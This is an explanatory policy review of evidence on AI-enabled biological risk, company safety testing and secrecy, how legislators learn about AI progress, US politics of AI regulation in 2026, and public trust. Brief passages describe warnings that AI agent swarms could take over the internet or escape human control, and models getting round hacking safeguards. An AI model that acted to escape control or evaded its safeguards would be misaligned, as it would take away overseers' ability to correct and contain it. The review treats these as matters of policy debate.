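Most people expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, but mainly because they overestimated beginners. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters expected AI to double the chance of success. The virologists' ratio matches the estimate for the three core tasks in Hong and colleagues' later statistical model. With only 17 virologists, this may be a coincidence, but a group that overestimated success rates did not necessarily overestimate AI's effect.

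The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. After learning the results, 65 of them answered again. The median fell to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it.

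They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. This makes sense if a successful attack depends on much more than laboratory work, in which case forecasters would still have to guess at much of the risk even after a perfect trial.

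### What experts thought a high test score would mean

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier study by the same institute, asked about test scores instead of laboratory work. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT.

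Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Annual risks this small are hard to picture, so it helps to work out what they would mean over ten years. If the annual risk is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is

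1 − (1 − p)^10

| Scenario | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The experts gave estimates only for 2028, so the ten-year figures are illustrations rather than their forecasts. The figures also cover all human-caused epidemics, including laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. In this study, AI's contribution is the difference between the baseline and the other rows.

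The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study gave a median of 0.3% even though o3 had passed the test months before their survey, so the fact that AI has passed it doesn't mean the risk must now be 1.5% a year. They were a different group, more than a third of them superforecasters. They also used a broader definition of an outbreak, which should have made their estimates higher if anything. One possible reason for the gap is that people who thought the test was a distant milestone expected a model that passed it to be much more capable in other ways too.

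The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Considered alone, the first mistake would suggest that experts worried too little, and the second that they worried too much, but neither shows whether their estimates of epidemic risk are too high or too low.

### What "cannot rule out" means

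AI companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone settles these questions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. It said that "clearly ruling out" this level of risk was no longer possible.

In other words, its tests no longer gave enough evidence that the model was below the threshold. Similarly, a waiter who can't rule out nuts in a sauce will tell a customer with a nut allergy to avoid it, even though he hasn't found any.

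While AI models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could point to the scores to reassure people that the risk was low. This stopped working as models began to beat experts on most of these tests, according to an account by one of the Active Site trial's organisers (METR, 2026).

Better evidence takes longer to produce than companies usually wait to release a finished model. The Active Site trial occupied four people full-time for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies launched four new leading models while it was running. METR's author suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests are reliable. Other trials present difficulties too, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running and interpreting them.

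"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable basis for a precaution, because wrongly calling a model safe could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. But it is a poor description of the risk, because a company can use the phrase whether it has tested a model thoroughly and found worrying signs or has barely tested it at all. Readers need to see the evidence to tell which is the case, and that evidence is often secret.

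### Why companies keep test details secret

A company could help an attacker by publishing exactly which dangerous tasks its model does well. According to SecureBio, the more closely a test matches a real threat, the more informative it is, but the stronger the case for keeping it private. The tests that outsiders can most easily check are therefore the least informative about the danger.

Ho and Berg found that companies also leave out details that seem harmless. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that score, or 125%. Nobody could reach that threshold if the maximum score were 100%. The maximum may have been higher, but Anthropic didn't report it, and doing so seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

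Of the eight companies that Ho and Berg examined in June 2025, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested their models for biological risk. Companies may also have a reason to test too lightly, since a worrying result could force them to add safeguards or delay a release.

Independent testers could see the sensitive details and publish only their conclusions. SecureBio suggests sharing private tests with outside auditors, and Ho and Berg would put more trust in results from government institutes and research organisations. But these groups often can't test the newest models before release. The public would still have to trust the testers, as it does with METR's evidence about Anthropic, though the secrecy in that case was mainly for commercial reasons.

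### The sceptics and SecureBio's reply

Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the available evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They noted that getting information is only an early step in an attack, and that no study they knew of had linked better access to information to success at later stages, such as laboratory work. They wanted researchers to examine the whole process and pay more attention to AI systems built for biology.

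Some of their evidence is now out of date. They reviewed studies of models such as GPT-4, before o3 beat most virologists and Active Site ran its trial. They also thought that obvious shortcomings limited the danger of the biology systems of the time. Guerra (2026) writes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses. Those scientists had a well-equipped laboratory, however, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

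Their main argument has held up better. The Active Site trial found a large gap between what models know and what beginners can do with them. But the trial covered only laboratory work with materials provided, so it still doesn't show how its results relate to an actual attack.

Ho and Berg agree with the sceptics that company tests in 2025 did not provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs develop biological weapons, and that the tests barely covered practical skills or access to a laboratory. But they think Anthropic was largely right to add its protections, because the same tests made the danger plausible. They disagree with the sceptics partly about who should have to prove their case. Peppin and colleagues want good evidence of a risk before policymakers devote so much attention to it, while Ho and Berg think uncertainty about a serious danger is enough to justify a precaution.

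SecureBio replies to critics of benchmarks that researchers need several kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments are easy to make but persuade few sceptics. Benchmarks are more convincing, and researchers can repeat them for every new model. Laboratory trials are more convincing still, but cost too much to run for every model. SecureBio therefore wants to use a few large trials to find out which benchmark questions predict success in the laboratory. For example, if beginners in a trial fail because a model gives bad advice about a certain step, researchers could test later models on that step without repeating the whole trial.

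SecureBio has an interest in defending benchmarks, since it makes one of the best known. The difference in cost between benchmarks and trials is also less clear than SecureBio suggests. METR's author puts the cost of creating the VCT at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, which is more than the Active Site trial cost. Benchmarks are much cheaper to run again, but many become too easy within months. The proposal to link benchmarks to trials is still good, and the recount by Rodriguez and colleagues is a step towards it.

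### Evidence from real users

Actual misuse would be the most direct evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biology research that the company found concerning. The largest trials have studied beginners instead, although SecureBio expects that the first people to cause harm with AI's help will more likely be people who could almost have done so without it.

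Even a biological attack might not settle how much AI adds to the risk. Investigators would have to work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI, which would be hardest if the attacker already had most of the necessary skills. SecureBio notes that investigations of earlier attacks took years, even though investigators didn't have to determine how much a chatbot had helped.

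## How do policymakers learn about AI progress, and what gets in the way?

Legislators may have to vote on AI before researchers have settled questions such as how much it adds to biological risk. Legislators without technical training depend on others to tell them what AI can do. Some work for AI companies, some for governments, and some write annual international reports.

### Where the information comes from

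| Channel | Who produces it | How soon it appears | What a legislator without technical training can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards (a company's documentation for a new model) and risk reports | The company that made the model | Usually when the model is released, or a few times a year | Whether the company thinks it has reached one of its own thresholds |
| Government AI institutes | Government scientists | Sometimes before release, if the company gives them access | Whether testers outside the company are worried |
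| *International AI Safety Report* | More than 30 writers | Once a year | What researchers know about each risk, and what they don't |
| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists and other experts | Once a year, with short briefs in between | The same, plus effects on human rights and the environment |
| Hearings | Witnesses invited by a committee | Whenever the committee schedules one | Answers to the legislator's own questions |
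| Staff | The legislator's aides | Often within a day | A short summary and advice on how to vote |
| Lobbyists | Companies and campaign groups | Often within a day | One side's case, sometimes with wording for a bill |

Policymakers often get the fastest information about AI progress from the people with the most at stake. A company knows its own model best, but it chooses what to publish. For example, a legislator who read the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could not have known that the private version described a doubling of the company's pace as plausible.

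Lobbyists can also supply the text of a law. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). It also circulated its own draft AI bill to lawmakers, and the draft leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. An aide who trusted Anthropic's reputation for caution would have had to compare the two bills closely to notice any such weakness.

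What legislators learn from a hearing depends on whom the committee invites. *Senate Hearing 119-284*, the record of a U.S. Senate hearing on AI in September 2025, lists one witness, White House science director Michael Kratsios. He also testified to the House in January 2026, where Democrats criticised the administration's campaign against state AI laws (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*). Such hearings can teach legislators a lot about the administration's plans but very little about the newest models. These two hearings may not be typical.

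### Two international reports

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, started the *International AI Safety Report* to get a shared account of the science. The 2026 edition came out on February 3 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries reviewed it, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers had the final say. The report makes no policy recommendations, so legislators who read it still have to work out what to do.

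The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report in July, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel doesn't recommend policies either, and it can't cover military uses of AI, including those involving biology, so a legislator on a defence committee would need another source for these.

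Both groups say policymakers face an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. But the two reports aren't independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, two more of the UN panel's members were senior advisers to the safety report, and the panel cites the safety report when it describes the dilemma. A legislator who read both reports could easily think two groups had reached the same conclusion independently.

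Policymakers could deal with the dilemma by agreeing on a rule before the evidence arrives. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes "if-then" triggers. For example, a government could decide now that an independent review must follow if models reach a certain ability or a certain kind of incident occurs. Legislators would then not have to restart the debate each time. Xavier has not tested the proposal, and somebody would still have to decide whether AI had reached the trigger. Anthropic and METR had trouble deciding whether progress had doubled, even with access to Anthropic's internal data.

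### What do officials actually know?

There is little direct evidence on how policymakers learn about AI progress. The UN panel's often-repeated finding is that "traditional policymaking has not been able to keep pace" with AI. Just before this, the panel compares how fast people adopted different technologies. The World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. For the finding itself, the panel cites a research project on what AI will look like in ten years. The finding is about how fast governments make rules, and a parliament can be slow even if all its members understand AI.

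The panel also found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff they need to understand rapid technological change and adapt to it, but it cites only one source and gives no numbers. A shortage of technical staff makes ignorance more likely, but we can't infer from it what any particular minister or legislator believes.

The forecasting panel that compared experts with the public included 119 policy researchers, but they may know much more about AI than legislators do, so we can't infer legislators' views from their forecasts.

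Researchers could test officials' knowledge by surveying legislators and their aides. The questions could include whether an eight-hour time horizon means that a model can work alone for eight hours, and whether a company that "cannot rule out" a danger has found evidence of it. Researchers could also put these questions to the public and ask the officials where they learned their answers. This would show whether officials are better informed than their voters and which sources of information help.

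For now, most of the evidence about how policymakers learn of AI progress is indirect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in what Trump administration officials said and did after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. The officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. They may have learned something new or decided their old position had become hard to defend.

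### Limited access, old figures and conflicting advice

Even a government with good technical staff may not see the best evidence. The UN panel says government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. In May 2026, European governments were still seeking access to models like Mythos to run their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Legislators can't get the missing evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic either, because the company removed much of it before publication.

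The information policymakers get may already be out of date. The safety report of February 2026 said AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, METR's figure for the best model was about six times as high by May. The UN panel's report of July said the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, but by November the reported figure was 3.6 months. At that rate, the task length in an annual report would be about a tenth of the current figure by the time the next edition came out.

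How much this matters depends on the decision. A legislator deciding whether the government should test AI models at all would probably reach the same answer whether the figure was half an hour or three hours. But a legislator who thinks the figure is still half an hour may see no harm in giving a new agency three years to get started.

News reports are quicker, but they can change the emphasis. The UN panel's summary says the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Le Poidevin's Reuters report on launch day opened with the warning that there are no guarantees AI won't cause catastrophic harm, which is closer to what Bengio said in the press release. The two statements are compatible, but scientists can rarely guarantee that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe, so readers can infer little from the lack of a guarantee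 about how likely one is.

Experts also give conflicting advice. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, has dismissed AI risks as overblown. Both know far more about AI than most legislators do, so a legislator can't decide between them on expertise alone. Both also have money at stake. AI companies would buy fewer Nvidia chips in a slowdown, and critics say that new rules would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals.

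### Why Trump rejected a slowdown

When a government doesn't act on a warning, people who take the warning seriously often conclude that the government hasn't understood it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested this in the press release for the UN panel's report, where he said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". But at the launch he suggested the opposite, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026). If the second statement is right, governments that still don't act must have other reasons.

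President Trump's response to Amodei is a good test because he explained his reasons at length. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) collects his statements. Trump's main argument was that the US leads China in AI and should keep its lead. This doesn't suggest that he underestimates AI, since someone who thought it was only a slightly better search engine would have little reason to care who won the race.

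But Trump also predicted that people will keep control of AI, and many researchers think he could be wrong. He called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." He seems to think the danger is small, so competition with China can't be the whole explanation.

He had at least heard the warnings, but he didn't believe them, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance had similar suspicions but accepted more of the danger. He said the administration was "concerned" about AI, but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of trying to shut out competitors and said that if Anthropic's unreleased models were so frightening,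 the company could slow down without anyone's permission.

Amodei wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China. He had not asked the US to slow down alone. Trump's argument about China is therefore stronger against a US-only slowdown than against the one Amodei proposed. Anyone who rejects Amodei's version because of China must also believe that China would refuse an agreement or break it.

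There was some reason to doubt that other governments would agree to slow AI development. Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts expected no deal when Trump and Xi met the following week. Knowing more about what AI models can do wouldn't help anyone predict whether China would keep a promise.

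Public statements are imperfect evidence of what politicians believe. A president who privately worried about AI might call the risk a hoax to reassure investors or avoid looking weak before a summit. We can be more confident about what the administration did.

### When the administration did act

In spring 2026 some officials became alarmed about AI, but action was still slow, which suggests that ignorance was not the main reason for inaction. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported that Bessent, the treasury secretary, had privately expressed alarm at how slowly AI policy was moving. He thought a senior White House cybersecurity official was taking too long to respond to Mythos, and the two sides fought over who should be in charge.

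Other officials disagreed about what to do, and more information about Mythos would not have settled their dispute over who was in charge. After the president's chief economic adviser discussed safety reviews for new models, the administration had to retract the suggestion of an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves medicines. On May 21 the White House again delayed an executive order on AI. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributed the delay to lobbying by technology executives.

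In June Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. The White House seemed to contradict this the same month when it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, fearing that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. It had to use export-control law because the US had no law specifically on AI safety. It also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks, who knew AI well, warned that such restrictions could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the race.

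So information about a danger can lead a government to act, even one that prefers light regulation. It may have helped that the danger was hacking, which governments have dealt with for decades and their own specialists can test. Nobody in government has similar experience with AI that speeds up AI research.

The administration's position kept changing after September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, a White House group called the SI Force had given the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Less than three months earlier, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. New evidence could explain the change, but so could the midterm elections in November or pressure from voters.

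### Bills for government evaluators

Some members of Congress want the government to have its own evaluators so it no longer has to rely on what companies choose to share. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the rule would apply to developers whose systems crossed a set threshold of computing power.

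That threshold shows how technical knowledge can matter even to legislators who already want to act. The safety report notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques companies apply after a model's initial training. Xavier therefore warns that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. Two models could use the same computing power in initial training and end up with very different abilities.

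Congress can also move faster than its reputation suggests. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks in summer 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By December 4 it was one of three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would have AI models evaluated and could block dangerous ones. Hashim and his colleagues describe how they differ:

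| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

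The SAFE AI Act would improve access the most. An evaluator inside a company could see unreleased models and internal test results, and tell the government about evidence too sensitive to publish. The public would no longer have to rely only on the company and assessors whose access it controls.

Access is of little use without people who can interpret what they see. The US government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a plan for federal testing and concluded that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The plan relied on private assessors, but the institute pointed out that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading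 developers.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. At that rate, assessing five companies twice a year would take about 275 weeks of work, or roughly six full-time staff. That is a small number for a government, though it leaves out the testing of individual models and any laboratory trials. Finding people with the right skills may be harder than paying for them, since AI companies want to hire the same people.

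Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time, and even at one doubling every seven months it would grow about sixfold. The new evaluators would need different tests from today's and would have to start designing them before the law took effect.

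## Is the problem a lack of information, or a lack of trust and agreement?

Government evaluators could give legislators better information about AI, but that will change decisions only if a lack of information is the obstacle. Trump's rejection of a slowdown, for example, rested partly on distrust of the companies that asked for one. The public may also know roughly what AI can do, yet disagree with experts about what will happen next or doubt the people warning them.

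### The deficit model

The "deficit model" is researchers' slightly disparaging name for the idea that people resist a science or technology because they don't know enough about it. The idea dates from the 1960s, and *Mapping mental models of science communication* notes that some of its main assumptions lack evidence. Many scientists still seem to believe it. According to *Scientists’ deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions*, earlier research found that scientists talk to the public mainly to inform people and to defend science against misinformation, and that building trust was one of their lowest priorities.

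The deficit model has some support. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. In every country except Morocco, people who knew more about science tended to have more positive attitudes to it. But the relationship was weak, at about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring that figure suggests that knowledge accounts for only 2% or 3% of the differences in attitudes. The survey's measure of knowledge was also crude, since one of its three questions was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

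Knowing more can also make people more worried. Sturgis and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about the science behind biofuels saw more risk in them. On some politically disputed subjects, people who know more are more supportive on average, but this isn't true of conservatives or religious people.

### Kahan's experiment with numbers

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues produced some of the best-known evidence against the deficit model. They asked Americans to interpret a table of results from an invented study. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A hasty reader compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities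 with gun control and 84% of those without, so the figures favour gun control.

People who were good with numbers did better than others when the table was about a skin cream or the right answer suited their politics, but no better when the right answer went against their politics. The most numerate people therefore disagreed most along political lines. If this result is right, teaching people more mathematics could make political disagreements worse.

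Later evidence is mostly against Kahan's finding that numerate people are more politically biased when they interpret data. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated his experiment with 2,355 Americans, using gun control and four other disputed topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the right answer when it suited their politics. But more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and on gun control the political bias appeared mainly among the less numerate. Of the ten earlier attempts by other researchers that the paper lists, one found Kahan's effect, six didn't, and three had mixed results.

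*Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies, though it couldn't establish whether they favoured their own side any less. Politics seems to bias how people read evidence, but there is little reason to think being good with numbers makes the bias worse.

### Does this apply to AI?

In one survey, AI experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country, yet in another, more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. These findings don't fit very well with the idea that knowledge makes people less afraid of a technology, as supporters of the deficit model have usually hoped, or more afraid, as people who complain that the public doesn't grasp AI progress often expect.

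Kahan's experiment applies only partly to AI. People can misread a benchmark table in a way that suits their politics, but no table contains the right answer to whether AI will escape human control. Political bias also requires political sides, which are still forming on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI. About eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

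Views on AI may become more clearly divided along political lines. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. He quotes the left-wing magazine *n+1* calling the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing. If he is right, some people may reject evidence of AI progress because accepting it feels like siding with AI companies. But left-wing voters may not share the magazine's opinions, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast.

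### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

The study of Lex Fridman's podcast guests by Koçak and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, shows in more detail what separates people who disagree about AI risk. It covers eight years of episodes. Language models split each argument into a conclusion and its supporting claims, then sorted the claims into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

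The researchers then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic, even if the two guests had never met. On existential risk, which includes human extinction, this produced 9,182 pairs, 82% of which had conflicting conclusions. For these pairs, the models looked for claims that couldn't both be true, setting aside any disagreement that would disappear if the guests settled a more basic one.

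The table sorts the remaining disagreements by kind of claim. The figures in brackets are what the shares would have been if guests had disagreed about each kind of claim in proportion to how often they made it.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
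| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

On existential risk and jobs, the guests mostly disagreed about what will happen and why. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs but disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the problem would correct itself. Values seemed to matter more in disagreements about relationships, though that part of the study was too small to be sure. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that AI companions can reduce loneliness but still thought real human contact was better.

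This is evidence against the deficit model, at least for podcast guests. Naam has likewise studied the same data as the forecasters he criticises, yet he thinks the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. But the study may understate how much missing information matters, because it counts a factual disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. It wouldn't count a case where one guest bases an argument on METR's time horizon and another has never heard of it. Most of the guests also knew far more about AI than the average voter does.

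Even people who agree on the facts may be slow to change their minds. In an earlier project, experts with opposing views worked together for months, but their views hardly moved closer. They too disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Koçak and colleagues think new evidence can still change forecasts and research can test claims about causes, but they worry that these disagreements could become matters of identity, which would make evidence much less persuasive.

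### Can listeners trust a company's warnings?

Most people can't check a forecast about AI, so they have to decide whom to believe. The people with the best information often work for companies that sell AI. Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction machine* that technology leaders have to emphasise AI's power in order to raise money. A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies to investors that the product is powerful, so listeners have some reason to discount warnings as well as boasts. Mulgan thinks the industry's safety initiatives also distract from regulation. His example is that companies set up university centres for AI ethics but never for AI governance.

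How far to discount a company's warning depends on how likely the company would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. If the company would warn 80% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 25%. But if warnings were bad for business, so that the company would warn 40% of the time when the danger was real and only 5% of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the estimate to 67%.

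Some warnings seem to go against the speaker's commercial interest. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. He has since proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic already has a 14-day version running internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The proposed law is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the internal limit. A law would also slow Anthropic's rivals, so it might do the company little harm or even protect its lead. A limit that only Anthropic accepts could put it at a disadvantage, and it partly meets David Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for permission. The more the limit delays Anthropic's work, the more convincing it is. Listeners can also compare a company's warnings with its lobbying, such as Anthropic's much-criticised draft bill.

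Warnings from people with less to gain are a better test. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Giving up his job is good evidence that he meant it, but he could still be wrong. Ken McCallum of MI5 doesn't sell AI either, though his warning about biological weapons was much more cautious.

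Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. Sinha, who criticises both panic and hype about AI, says that safety fears have taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023. People who remember these scares may reasonably be sceptical of the next one, but past scares about weaker models are poor evidence about stronger models.

The public seems to distrust AI companies without dismissing the danger of AI. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have given both answers. Some may fear AI partly because they distrust the people building it.

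*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that the deeper problem is a political and economic system that fails to make AI serve the public. People can hold that view whether they think AI is improving quickly or slowly, so more facts about AI models wouldn't necessarily reassure them.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that institutions matter more than the latest capabilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species and expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change.

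This position is compatible with AI being impressive, because an excellent model can still have little effect if hospitals and companies don't change how they work. Some readers came round to the position after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told these readers that they might not have understood the argument.

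By November 2026, the position had shifted, though more in emphasis than in substance. That month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want serious institutional reforms and criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. But they still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capabilities do.

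Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight to test it in patients. If AI cuts discovery to one month, patients still have to wait about eight years. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question should be how to make drug testing faster, which a sceptic might not go on to ask.

On this view, someone who ignores benchmark scores and worries about jobs, children and fraud hasn't failed to understand AI. Employers decide which jobs to give to AI, schools decide how pupils may use it, and banks decide how to check that a caller is real. These decisions may affect a person's life more than the next model's time horizon does, and voters have more influence over them. People can also worry about both kinds of problem. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep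 AI under human control.

### Could AI outrun institutions?

Critics reply that some dangers will arrive before institutions can adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns that superintelligent AI could bring tremendous changes, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, the essay could still be correct. The stronger objections concern the two dangers that depend least on ordinary people adopting AI.

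A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but an AI company can start using its own model to automate research as soon as the model works. If this sped up AI research enough, several generations of models could arrive before schools, courts and legislatures had adapted to the first.

Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think most tests exaggerate how close it is, because they use tasks whose success is easy to check. In their own tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that agents may be getting better at this kind of work. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the case for expecting slow change will weaken.

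The other danger is biological risk. A technology has to reach many people before it transforms an economy, but a small group could start a pandemic. Hospitals and governments would then have to respond quickly, so slow institutions would make things worse. Attackers face obstacles too. Most beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial failed even with AI's help. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding harm instead of relying only on making models safe or restricting access.

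### Three governments that asked the public

If institutions set the pace, it matters whether they listen to the people they serve. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied three governments that had invited public comments on AI.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | A national plan for ethical and sustainable AI | AI models that anyone can download |
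| Open for comments | June 1–August 4, 2023 | January 29–February 6, 2024 | February 20–March 27, 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
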